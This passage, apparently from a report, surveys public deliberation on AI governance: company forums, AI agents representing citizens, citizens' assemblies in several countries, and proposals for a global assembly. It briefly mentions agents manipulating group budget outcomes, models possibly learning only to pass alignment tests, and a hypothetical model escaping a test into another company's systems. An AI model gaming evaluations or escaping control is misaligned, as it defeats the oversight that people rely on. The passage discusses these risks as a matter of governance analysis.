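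Unlike a company's own forum, a joint forum gives all six companies the same public advice, so outsiders can compare what each does with it and notice if one ignores it. This works only if the companies report what they did. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, updated in March 2026, lists the findings but no resulting product changes. Stanford said that more companies would join a second forum in 2026.

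### Can AI agents stand in for the public?

A weekend forum can get through only a few dozen proposals. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind tested whether AI could take part on people's behalf. In their system, an AI agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a written discussion with other agents. Another AI system drafts the group's decision.

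In the main experiment, 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget between four AI safety priorities. They gave an average satisfaction rating of 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. On these ratings, agents closed a little over half of the gap between the single AI system and direct participation. The researchers report that agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap, a figure that comes from a separate questionnaire. Agents did better on fairness, where people rated being represented almost as highly as taking part.

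Taking part in the study meant a discussion with four AI agents. Nobody deliberated with other people, so the study can't show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. One participant complained, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." When asked whether they would prefer an agent or a discussion with other humans, participants were evenly split.

Influence also depended on how the agents behaved. The researchers ran 5,947 discussions between agents that represented simulated people, and measured how close each group's budget came to what each simulated person wanted. Agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, and those built on Claude had more than those built on the four other models. Someone who understood this could use it to get more than a fair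 share of the budget. Eighty per cent of the human participants were at least moderately worried about such manipulation.

Simulated people were poor substitutes for real ones. In an earlier experiment, AI systems played members of the public with invented life stories, and their agents discussed rules for large groups of AI agents working together. The simulated people were so easily satisfied that all 1,000 discussions ended at the first opportunity. A company that consulted only simulated people might never hear an objection like the one from Amsterdam's Participation Council, which listened to the city's case for its fraud model and still told the city to stop. Anthis and colleagues did not intend their simulations to forecast human behaviour, and they recommend agents as "an amplifier of human input rather than a replacement".

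They also suggest that agents could consider information that companies can't share with the public. This might allow public input on subjects such as the security of unreleased models. But people couldn't check what their agents had seen or why the agents had agreed to something, so a company could claim public support for a decision that no member of the public could examine.

### Who kept the final decision

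The table puts the five questions to the three companies' exercises. For Meta it covers the 2023 forum.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could participants see? | One another's statements | Selected prompts, with four answers to each | Briefing materials, experts' answers and other people's arguments |
| Who chose them? | A survey company working for the researchers | OpenAI | YouGov, in countries Meta selected |
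| Who set the agenda? | The researchers, though participants wrote most of the statements | OpenAI, which selected the prompts | Meta chose the subject and developed the materials with Stanford |
| What came out? | The votes, the method and both constitutions | The rankings and a summary of OpenAI's decisions | Stanford's full results and Meta's own account of its response |
| What followed? | An experimental model | Some changes to the Model Spec, with others deferred or refused | Some influence on notices, memory and default style, according to Meta |

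Each company was free to reject the result. Anthropic had not promised to use the public's constitution in a product, although it later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Meta says that its forums "inform" decisions. After the 2023 forum, Democracy Technologies quoted a Meta representative as saying that the company was still working out how to use such input, but that "the commitment is very real".

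The companies have some good reasons for keeping the final decision. One is OpenAI's concern about mass manipulation, since a popular rule can still be dangerous. Huang and colleagues were careful not to claim that 1,002 people spoke for the American public, let alone for everyone Claude's answers might affect. Meta says its forums deal with long-term questions, so one result may influence many decisions over several years. That may be true, but it also makes the forums' effect very hard to trace.

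A company that refuses a proposal for any of these reasons can still explain why. OpenAI did this best, because it published the participants' rankings, said it had rejected some proposals and gave its reasons. The Model Spec is also public, so an outsider can compare the rankings with the next version and see whether the rules moved in the direction participants wanted. Anthropic's published data let anyone recalculate the consensus scores and check which statements qualified. Neither company's data can show whether a model follows its rules in use. Checking that requires the kind of testing outside evaluators do.

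Outsiders can check what participants in Meta's forums said, but they have to rely on the company to learn what it did. In November 2025, Meta held another forum, on wearable devices, and asked 550 people in India and the United States who should decide the rules for that technology.

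## Citizens' assemblies on AI in Taiwan, Europe and the United States

Governments, universities and non-profits have also run assemblies on AI without an AI company in charge. Some asked what the public thinks about AI in general, while others dealt with a single problem or one government's own use of AI.

### Taiwan's assembly on deceptive content

In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry held an online assembly on deceptive content. Scammers were running social media advertisements in which celebrities appeared to recommend investments. The ministry texted about 200,000 random phone numbers and selected about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population. The participants spent a day in video discussions in groups of about ten, using the same Stanford software as Meta's forums.

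Participants supported making large platforms verify who was behind an advertisement, and holding platforms responsible if they failed to. In July 2024 the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large advertising platforms to check advertisers' identities. Under the law, a platform that breaks the rules can share liability for a victim's losses.

Taiwan had already started this policy in 2023, when it changed its law on investment advice so that platforms could be liable for fraudulent investment advertisements. The assembly may have made it easier for politicians to extend that approach to other advertisements, but a government already committed to fighting fraud might have passed the later law without it.

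In the introduction to an interview with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time of the assembly, Frazier (2026, *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*) notes that polls indicate only broadly how people would judge particular proposals. Taiwan's question was narrow enough for participants to judge specific measures, and the ministry that asked it was part of a government that could draft a law.

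### Belgium's panel on AI in Europe

Belgium's foreign ministry convened 60 people to discuss a much broader question, how AI should develop in Europe. They met over three weekends between February and April 2024, while Belgium chaired the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate EU laws. The organisers paid each member €320, arranged child care and interpreters, and put up those who lived far from Brussels in hotels.

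The panel had to consider AI's risks and opportunities, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, the final report by the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, says the organisers wanted a vision of the future instead of recommendations to particular bodies, because technical advice would soon be out of date. They also left out explanations of how AI works. Members tried 15 AI applications, chose their own themes and questioned academics, business people and a minister responsible for digital policy.

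The panel agreed almost unanimously on nine messages. Most are general, for example that AI should help workers without replacing them. The section on the economy suggests a tax on profits from AI and a universal basic income, but members admitted that they had not reached a fully developed view and asked for a separate panel on the subject. Two members doubted they knew enough to include the section.

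Members were surprised to learn that the EU's AI Act treated deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, as low-risk, and they wanted the EU to classify them as high-risk. But negotiators had already settled the text. The Act that came into force that August requires labels on deepfakes but does not classify them as high-risk. A panel held a year earlier could have made the request while negotiators could still change the classification.

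The panel finished its work on 21 April, and the organisers planned a closing event for 25 May. Members asked decision makers to follow up on their work and complained that the Belgian media had shown little interest in it.

### Twenty proposals from French-speaking Switzerland

The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva. No government convened it, and the centre and a charitable foundation paid for it. Forty people met for four days in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the results, along with those of a survey that 734 residents answered beforehand.

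Members first heard from experts and two national members of parliament. They then grouped their concerns into eight subjects, narrowed these to five, and split into five groups to draft objectives and proposals, which the whole assembly debated and amended. The 20 proposals include:

- a federal office for AI and new technologies
- a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses
- a label that certifies human creative work
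- a right for authors to refuse the use of their work by AI
- an independent body to audit whether AI users and providers follow ethical rules

The assembly's priorities differed from those in the survey. When respondents could name up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, protecting personal data received 36 per cent of all answers, while preventing unemployment received 9 per cent and fair access 5 per cent. One of the assembly's five subjects was work, and another was access and education. Discussion may have persuaded people to give these issues more weight, but the comparison can't establish that, because the assembly could choose five subjects and survey respondents only two.

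Another proposal calls for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL as one possible recipient. One of the organisers, a professor from EPFL's AI centre, had given the opening presentation on Swiss AI projects. Members may have had good reasons to want more research, and 57 per cent of survey respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies. But an organiser that stands to gain from a recommendation should not be the main source of expert advice on it.

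The report calls the proposals "a working basis" for academic and political reflection, and says the next step is to explore how they could inform later debates. Most of the proposals would need action by federal or cantonal authorities, which had not commissioned the assembly.

### Snohomish County's rules for its own AI

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has about 870,000 residents. In July 2025 its council voted 3–1 to hold a citizens' assembly (usually called a civic assembly in the United States) on how the county government should use AI. Council members Nate Nehring, a Republican, and Jared Mead, a Democrat, championed the idea. Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, ran the assembly, and five foundations paid for it.

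The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports that Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters and used software to select a representative group of 40. *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article sponsored by a company whose chief executive spoke to the assembly, reports that 32 of the 40 came on the first day and 29 completed the process. Each member received $500 for about 40 hours over three weekends in May and June 2026.

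The fullest account is *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), from the local radio station KNKX. The station's reporter also spoke to the assembly about earlier coverage of AI in local government. Members studied a list of the AI tools the county already had, including cameras that read licence plates and a system that suggests questions for emergency call operators to ask. Some members were annoyed to find so many decisions already made.

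Members could not ask county staff about any of these tools. Nehring had recommended sending people from the IT department, but the county executive's office kept staff away "to protect the independence of the process". Staff could have influenced members, but organisers can deal with that by inviting critics as well. Without staff, nobody could tell members how often the emergency call system was wrong or what operators did when it was.

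A recommendation needed 80 per cent support to pass, and 35 did. Members agreed unanimously that the county should use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem. They also voted that:

- an employee must check any algorithm's decision that harms a resident, and the resident must be able to appeal
- the county must tell residents immediately when they are communicating with an AI system
- the county must audit its AI systems, at intervals that depend on how risky each one is
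- a new oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees should supervise the county's use of AI

A recommendation that AI should not replace whole departments or types of job got 79 per cent of the vote. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the number required. The final report still listed it, along with several dozen others that had majority support.

These recommendations are much easier to act on than the Belgian panel's messages, because the county controls the systems they cover. Members debated a numerical standard for audits. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15 per cent, and others wanted a limit closer to 5 per cent. Residents who depend on the service have a good claim to help set this limit, even if a technical auditor measures the error rate.

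### The Brussels jury on electricity shortages

Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel asked a citizens' jury of Brussels residents to consider a still narrower subject, an AI system that would decide which households got electricity, and how much, during a shortage. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, describe three eight-hour sessions in which jurors heard from a computer scientist and a legal scholar, wrote short stories about a future with the system, and illustrated them with an image generator.

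The narrow subject forced jurors to make choices that the Belgian panel could avoid. In one exercise they had to decide which of two fictional households should get power first, knowing only a few details about each. They argued about vulnerability, solidarity and fairness, and came to doubt that a ranking could properly account for people's circumstances. Their discussion suggested that some such choices might be too complex for an AI system.

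The jurors' final list of principles includes a rule that the system must not cut off a household until its situation has been validated. The Belgian panel had also wanted people to stay involved in what AI does (a "human in the loop"), but the jury's rule is more useful to a designer because it identifies the decision that needs a check. The jurors also wanted the system to collect as little data as possible, favour disadvantaged people, take account of users' objections, and be open to audits written in ordinary language.

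But the system did not exist, and there was no dataset, model or plan to deploy it, so the researchers could not answer jurors' repeated questions about what data it would use and how it would reach decisions. The jury could therefore examine a specific use of AI but not a specific product. It could not have found a biased input the way outside investigators did with real systems.

The researchers had also told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should ration electricity at all, because their project was about AI and a jury that rejected AI would have been of little use to them. One juror complained afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". Amsterdam's Participation Council, by contrast, was free to reject the city's welfare model, and it told the city to abandon it.

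Pop Stefanija and Heyman judge their own jury by two tests. The first is whether it treated people without technical or legal training as worthwhile sources of knowledge and gave them the means to understand and discuss the subject. They think it partly did, but regret inviting only academic experts and leaving out people who ran local energy-sharing schemes.

They are more critical on the second test, which is whether the results could change the technology. They had hoped that a jury would improve on the vague lists of principles that experts and companies produce, but it ended up with a similar list. They still consider juries promising for AI ethics, and suggest that a more mature technology would give jurors real experience to draw on. They also argue that the people affected should help define the problem before anyone offers AI as the solution.

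### Who takes part

The table shows how many people were willing to take part, and how many stayed.

| | Invited | Volunteered | Selected | Present at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 16,200, by letter | 1,170 | 60 | 57 |
| French-speaking Switzerland | 7,000, by letter | 177 | 40 | At least 39 |
| Snohomish County | About 15,000, by letter | – | 40 | 29 |
| Brussels jury | Anyone, online and in the street | 100 | 20 | 9 |

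About 7 per cent of the people Belgium invited signed up. In Switzerland only 2.5 per cent were willing and able to attend all four days.

To recruit people who usually stay away, Belgium sent half of its letters to people in less favourable economic circumstances. It wanted 22 per cent of the panel, or about 13 people, to have no more than a lower secondary education, but only ten members did. The panel also had 19 members with higher education from outside a university, compared with a target of about 13.

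The Swiss organisers could compare volunteers with everyone who answered the survey. Of the volunteers, 49 per cent had a degree, against 44 per cent of all respondents, and 7 per cent placed themselves on the far right, against 11 per cent of all respondents. The lottery corrected the difference in education but only slightly reduced the political one. The comparison leaves out the nine in ten people who never answered the survey. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew little about AI, and those people might have had different worries about it.

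Snohomish County's organisers also had about 250 invitations delivered by hand to social service organisations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. Civic Genius argues that paying members and providing child care brings in working families who seldom attend public meetings. Public meetings are a fair comparison, because the usual alternative to an assembly is a council hearing, which attracts an even less representative group.

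A carefully selected panel can become unrepresentative when members drop out. By its last session, the Brussels jury had fewer than half of the 20 people chosen to represent the city. The Belgian panel kept almost all its members, perhaps because it paid them only after they had attended the whole panel, and because organisers phoned each person and offered help throughout.

### Do members learn and change their minds?

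Members of the Belgian panel answered the same questions before and after it. Their average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, which is surprising because the panel warned in its report of rising unemployment and a threat to many professions. Members' trust in politics hardly changed. Members of the Swiss assembly also reported a more favourable view of AI by the end, a statistically significant change.

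The Belgian report says its figures "clearly confirm" that panels transform people's attitudes, but it describes no control group like the one in Meta's 2023 forum. Attitudes can also change without learning, and neither the Belgian nor the Swiss report gives results from a test of what members knew about AI before and after taking part.

The better evidence of learning comes from what members said and wrote. The Belgian panel disagreed with a particular classification in a new law. In Snohomish County, members asked what would happen to residents' data if another company bought the supplier. Mead thought these members probably knew more about AI than the council members who would vote on their proposals.

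Opinions in Snohomish County moved in different directions. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county from using AI but came to accept that it could help with services such as translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who wanted the county to be more efficient, said he now gave more weight to social effects and fairness. These are only two people, whom a journalist chose to interview, but their accounts fit what deliberation is supposed to do.

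### Can organisers steer the result?

If members always became keener on AI after hearing from its supporters, a company or government could use an assembly to manufacture consent. The Belgian panel gives some reason to worry about this. A Microsoft employee sat on its oversight committee, other Microsoft staff were among the speakers and advisers, and members first saw demonstrations of what AI could do. Their trust in AI then rose by more than a point.

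However, the same members wrote that a few companies held too much power over AI, and gave OpenAI, Microsoft's close partner, as an example. They called monopolies unsustainable and a danger to democracy.

Members also noticed when organisers limited what they could discuss. Jessica Rhodes, a school employee in Snohomish County, said the facilitators were "very dismissive" of concerns about the environmental effects of data centres and kept returning to the county's use of AI. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix. The director of Civic Genius replied that the discussion had to focus on what the county controls. The organisers set this limit, though it is reasonable if an assembly wants the county to act on its advice.

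A participant in the Brussels jury spotted the bias in the question but could not change it. These cases suggest that organisers have more influence over what members can discuss than over their opinions about it. None of the four processes tested this directly, for example by giving different groups different briefings.

Members' ratings are weak evidence of neutrality. The Swiss members gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, but people who have heard only one selection of experts can't easily tell what another selection would have said. An outside evaluation would be better evidence. The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026) reported that the Federation for Innovation in Democracy would independently evaluate the Snohomish County assembly. But the federation's North American branch was also due to advise on the design, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish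 County Civic Assembly*, so the federation would be evaluating a process it had helped to create.

### What happened to the recommendations

Taiwan's assembly has the clearest link to a law, although the government was already moving in that direction. The effects of the Belgian and Swiss assemblies are harder to trace because so many of their recommendations are broad aims. For instance, a government could claim to be acting on a call to invest in AI training by pointing to almost any course it already funds.

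Snohomish County offers a better test, because its council knew in advance that specific recommendations were coming. Accounts differ on what the council had promised. The National Civic League said only that it would "formally receive" the recommendations. The Herald expected the council to respond after public hearings, explaining which proposals it planned to implement and why. *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an article by the German democracy group Mehr Demokratie, says the council had agreed to respond, but the group wrote the article with the help of AI.

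Members presented their report to the council on 8 July 2026. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, covered the council's recognition of their work a few days later. This recognition did not decide whether the council would adopt the 35 recommendations. Nehring and Mead were due to speak about the assembly at an online event on 2 November. *Assembling in the Age of AI*, New America's announcement of the event, describes what members had approved but does not mention anything the council had adopted. Four months is a short time for a council that has to hold hearings, and it may still turn some of the recommendations into law.

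None of these assemblies could make a developer hand over information or appear for questioning. Company speakers in Belgium and Snohomish County were invited and chose to attend, and Snohomish County's executive kept its own staff away without penalty. Members also had no right to meet again and check what had happened to their advice. In Bovens's terms, the assemblies could express a judgment but could not call anyone to account.

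Some members saw this weakness and proposed fixes. The Swiss assembly suggested audits and further citizens' assemblies to check how authorities carry out AI policy. In Snohomish County, Mhindra Lukka, an assembly member, wanted the proposed oversight board to classify each of the county's AI systems by risk and decide how to audit it. Both ideas would continue scrutiny after the original assemblies ended, but only if the authorities adopted them.

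## Proposals to give citizens' assemblies power over AI development

The assemblies in Taiwan, Europe and the United States could only advise. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, want an assembly drawn from the whole world to go much further and help set the pace at which companies develop the most capable AI. Other proposals would give assemblies seats on a company's board, a hearing at the United Nations or a veto over uses of data. All these proposals need a way for people without technical training to judge systems that even their developers don't fully understand.

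### Dividing the work between companies, experts and citizens

In *Deep Learning Meets Deep Democracy*, Buhmann and Fieseler (2022) argue that AI needs well-informed public debate about its goals as well as its methods. They see two obstacles: AI systems are opaque, and experts know far more about them than citizens do, which weakens trust and makes it hard for citizens to deliberate.

Their answer relies on the idea of a deliberative system, a network of places where people discuss public questions, such as parliaments, expert committees, the press and mini-publics. No single venue has to both include everybody and master every technical detail. Buhmann and Fieseler therefore ask where in the network people from the AI industry should contribute their knowledge. They set out responsibilities that the industry would meet by engaging with experts in some venues and non-experts in others.

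Research on responsible innovation commonly distinguishes three duties of a company: to avoid harm, to do good, and to help build institutions that can decide what counts as harm or good. The third duty gives the public a role. For a system that ranks emergency calls, for example, the developer could give specialists its code and test records. The specialists could measure the error rates and explain them to citizens, including any points on which they disagree. Citizens could then decide, without reading any code, which errors are tolerable and who should bear the risk, and the developer would answer their questions. Snohomish County's assembly, which met without county staff, had nobody to fill the developer's role.

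The approach requires extensive cooperation from companies. A company that benefits from public ignorance has a reason to explain as little as possible, and it could use any explanation of its own product to promote it. The specialists who explain the product to citizens therefore have to be independent of the company, and someone has to have the power to make the company cooperate.

### The race as a stag hunt

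Landemore and Tang published their proposal eleven days after Anthropic's chief executive called for AI to improve more slowly. By then more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to support an international slowdown. Landemore and Tang argue that agreeing on the need to slow down isn't enough, because companies fear losing to each other, and so do the American and Chinese governments. The race between governments makes the race between companies harder to stop, since "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument in the United States against binding regulation.

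Landemore and Tang think a race like this is closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma people often compare it to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing whatever the other does. The stag hunt is based on a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which a party of hunters can bring down a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and the rest then go hungry. They would all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only after losing faith in the others. In AI, the stag is development slow enough to make safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

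Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. The table gives the value of each outcome to one developer.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

A developer that is sure its rival will hold back should hold back too, because that is worth 4 and racing is worth 3. If it is sure the rival will race, it should race, because that is worth 2 and holding back is worth 0. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is the better choice only if p is above two thirds.

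Having more rivals makes this much harder. Suppose the developer has five, and the slowdown fails if any one of them races. If each is 90 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. The developer should therefore race, even though each rival is very likely to keep its word.

On this view, developers would slow down without being forced to if they had good enough evidence that the others were doing the same. But if a lead were worth 5 instead of 3, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is better whatever the rival does, and no amount of evidence would help.

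Which game the governments are playing depends on how much they value winning. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes President Trump's response to calls for a slowdown: "whoever wins AI, wins". A government that believes this may well prefer a lead to a shared slowdown. Landemore and Tang think a lead is worth less because it might ruin everyone, including the leader, but this will not persuade a government that doubts the danger. The American public may be closer to Landemore and Tang's view. In the five national polls Hendrix compares, between 55 and 77 per cent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But the pollsters worded their questions differently, and people who want AI to slow down may not want America to slow down first.

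### A witness that rivals could trust

According to Landemore and Tang, developers need verification and a witness whom every party finds credible before they can trust one another. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could supply some of the verification, because they could see whether a company was keeping to its pace. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds the evaluators apply. A competitor could suspect that the evaluators were lenient to keep their access, or that the company had chosen a threshold it knew it could meet, and a foreign government would have even more reason to be suspicious.

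Landemore and Tang want an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. It would consider the pace of frontier AI, which could differ between kinds of systems. In a Japanese television interview, summarised in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang said that safe and useful forms of AI such as translation should keep accelerating, and that computing power intended for systems far beyond human understanding should go to those safer uses instead. An assembly would have to decide which systems belong in each category, how much risk justifies a pause, and what evidence would allow work to resume.

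The assembly's verdict would have force because a company that expected its rivals to respect it would have a reason to do the same. Replacing the companies' thresholds with the assembly's would answer one objection to embedded evaluators. But members of the public can't inspect a data centre, so the assembly would still rely on evaluators to find out which companies were complying, and the evaluators would still rely on companies to let them in. Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises also don't give anyone access to a Chinese laboratory.

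In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) compares the problem with the hole in the ozone layer. Tang argues that voluntary pledges let an unconstrained rival pull ahead of whoever stops first, and that investors made companies switch refrigerants only once the Montreal Protocol set a deadline. The comparison supports shared rules, but it gives less support to the idea that assurance can replace coercion, because the Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that refused to join.

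### A worldwide consultation through chatbots

A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), had set out a different plan, which concerns what AI is for and who should govern it. Its goal is a global "constitution" for AI, produced in three stages:

1. AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months, and the results could show where regions disagree.
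2. People would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would report to a global assembly. It could approve, amend or replace the text. The United Nations would be the natural convener.

Landemore includes the first stage because she fears there is too little time for the third. Landemore, Sorota and Tang had already called for a global assembly in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), and Landemore would still prefer to begin with in-person meetings. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, more people than any government has contact with.

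Landemore accepts that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity. The models are not neutral either. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 models with a survey of values in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's and tended to show less moral diversity than exists across the world. Having several models debate could produce a record of their disagreements, but a handful of companies would still control them all. These companies would collect the public's views about their own industry and supply the tools that summarise those views. Later stages could correct the draft, although people who amend a text usually start from its categories.

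Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the constitution would not be enforceable in court, but campaigners could cite it and governments that ignored it would damage their reputations. Landemore also suggests that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable supplies of chips and computing power. These would be consequences in Bovens's sense. But other countries would have to impose them, and the United States, home to Nvidia and most of the leading AI companies, has less to fear from a chip shortage than almost any other country.

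In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Landemore recalls an earlier proposal, made with the philosopher John Tasioulas, to replace or supplement OpenAI's appointed board members with a citizens' assembly drawn from all over the world. A company's board can dismiss its chief executive, a far stronger sanction than any of the assemblies on AI has had. But when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, he was back within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave. Citizens on that board would have had the legal power to remove him but might have found it just as hard to make the decision last.

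### More modest designs

Several groups want public deliberation to feed into existing institutions. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global deliberation to become part of the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The campaign's supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Its white paper, as summarised by the Social Science Research Council, asks the leaders of AI governance to create "docking points", where officials would hear and respond to evidence from public deliberations around the world. The Belgian and Swiss assemblies would have benefited from one, because no institution had to respond to their reports.

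So far, most of the progress has come from the campaign itself, which launched the white paper in July 2026, published recommendations for the next UN dialogue at the end of that month, and held workshops in September to design a toolkit for local assemblies. None of these steps commits the UN to anything. A Global Citizens' Assembly, a more ambitious body, may be able to help. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were setting one up, though its first subject was to be climate change.

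At a one-day event on data and AI in Britain, 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public called for a citizens' assembly on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Oliver Escobar, the professor who designed the event, said AI was changing public services and everyday life "at a pace that has outrun meaningful public input". The event was a meeting of stakeholders, not a mini-public, and the government has no duty to act on its advice.

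A committee of the Irish parliament has also recommended a citizens' assembly on AI. This recommendation carries more weight because Ireland has an established process for citizens' assemblies. Parliament sets up an assembly by resolution, the assembly reports back, and politicians then decide what to do. An assembly's proposals on abortion led to a referendum in 2018, in which two thirds of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. But a committee can't convene an assembly by itself, and politicians have set aside the advice of some earlier assemblies.

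"Consent assemblies" would decide only how people's data is used, but their decisions could be more binding. An organisation that wanted to use people's data, for instance to train a model on health records, would have to ask a randomly chosen group of those people, who could refuse or set conditions. There is a case for deciding collectively because most people can't study every request, and data about one person can reveal facts about relatives or neighbours. A contract or law would have to make the refusal binding. An assembly's approval also could not replace individual consent where the law requires it, as European data protection law sometimes does.

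### Why should everyone else defer?

Cristina Lafont, a political philosopher at Northwestern University, has made the best-known argument against letting mini-publics take decisions. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that this would require citizens who don't take part to defer blindly to those who do.

The members of a citizens' assembly resemble the public at the start, but they change their minds as they hear evidence, and by the end their opinions may differ a good deal from the public's. If members vote 70 to 30 to halt some kind of AI research, a citizen who was not there can't tell which side they would have joined after hearing the same evidence. The result therefore gives this citizen little reason to think that it matches their own considered view, and they can't vote the members out if they dislike it.

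Defenders of assemblies reply that people already defer to trial juries and elected legislators. Lafont's argument allows for both. Voters choose legislators whose positions they know and can remove them later. A jury applies laws it did not make, whereas an assembly that set the pace of AI development would be making the rule.

The Irish procedure is a better reply, because the assembly on abortion made a proposal and the whole electorate decided. Landemore's third stage also includes referendums. But nobody can hold a binding worldwide referendum, so the problem is hardest to solve for the global assembly that Landemore and Tang propose.

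A global citizens' assembly's small size would weaken its claim to represent the world's population. In an assembly of 150 people with seats in proportion to population, each member would represent about 55 million people. China would have about 26 members and the United States about six, while a country the size of Switzerland would probably have none. Organisers could reserve seats for small countries or for those with large AI industries, but each adjustment would be a political choice that the countries that lost out could challenge. An American president who wanted to ignore the verdict could easily find a reason in how the seats were allocated.

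Lafont would keep mini-publics and use them to challenge official decisions and alert other citizens to issues they have overlooked. If an informed assembly rejected a policy that most voters accepted, campaigners could use the assembly's reasons to reopen the debate, but voters could still disagree.

### Who controls the question and the evidence

An assembly with power over AI companies would attract much more lobbying than one that only advises. Pressure is easiest to apply before members arrive, because whoever writes the question can exclude answers they dislike, as the organisers of the Brussels jury did. For example, a company or government could ask only how fast AI should advance, even though many people want to know whether it should advance at all.

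Organisers can reduce this risk by letting members rewrite the question and by having people from opposing camps choose the experts. The Belgian panel's criticism of large AI companies showed that members are less pliable than the objection assumes. But these protections don't give members access to undisclosed information.

Even full disclosure might not be enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report how their models score on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that people are talking about verifying and auditing safety claims before the science can support it.

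A defender of assemblies could reply that evaluators should estimate the risk and citizens should decide how much risk is acceptable. That works well for a bridge, because engineers can reasonably estimate the chance of collapse. For loss of control over AI, one expert may put the risk at 10 per cent and another far below 1 per cent, and no experiment can yet settle who is right. An assembly would be making a technical judgment if it chose between them, and would hand over much of its decision if it simply accepted one evaluator's figure. It might be most sensible for the assembly to hear evaluators who disagree and ask each what evidence would change their mind. It could then decide how cautious to be while the dispute lasts, since uncertainty about the facts doesn't make the experts' tolerance for risk any better than the public's.

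### Speed and enforcement

DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, concedes in *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* (2026) that they are "resource-intensive, slow, and hard to scale". Selecting and briefing members can take months, during which AI companies may release several new models. The Belgian panel's request on deepfakes came too late to change the EU's law.

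Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that AI tools for summarising people's contributions could extend deliberation beyond the tens or hundreds who fit in a mini-public. Using these tools would bring back the worry about the models' own values. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (August 2026), has a more promising answer to the slowness of assemblies. An assembly could meet before an emergency and set the limits within which officials may act. For instance, it could decide what should happen if a model breaks out of a test and enters another company's systems. Officials could then respond within hours, though they would have to interpret the limits when something unexpected happened, as they do with any law.

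Enforcement is harder. In a paper on governing AI locally, DemocracyNext objects that at the global level "there is no public authority with teeth". It prefers to build public engagement close to where organisations use AI. That makes sense for a county's emergency call system, since the county can switch it off, but it does little about the training of a frontier model, which may affect people in every county and few local governments could stop.

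National governments come between these two levels and have power over the companies in their territory. A legislature could require a regulator to answer an assembly's findings within a fixed period, or let the assembly order an audit. This would oblige someone with authority to respond, though it would not restrain rival developers abroad.

### The power to contest decisions

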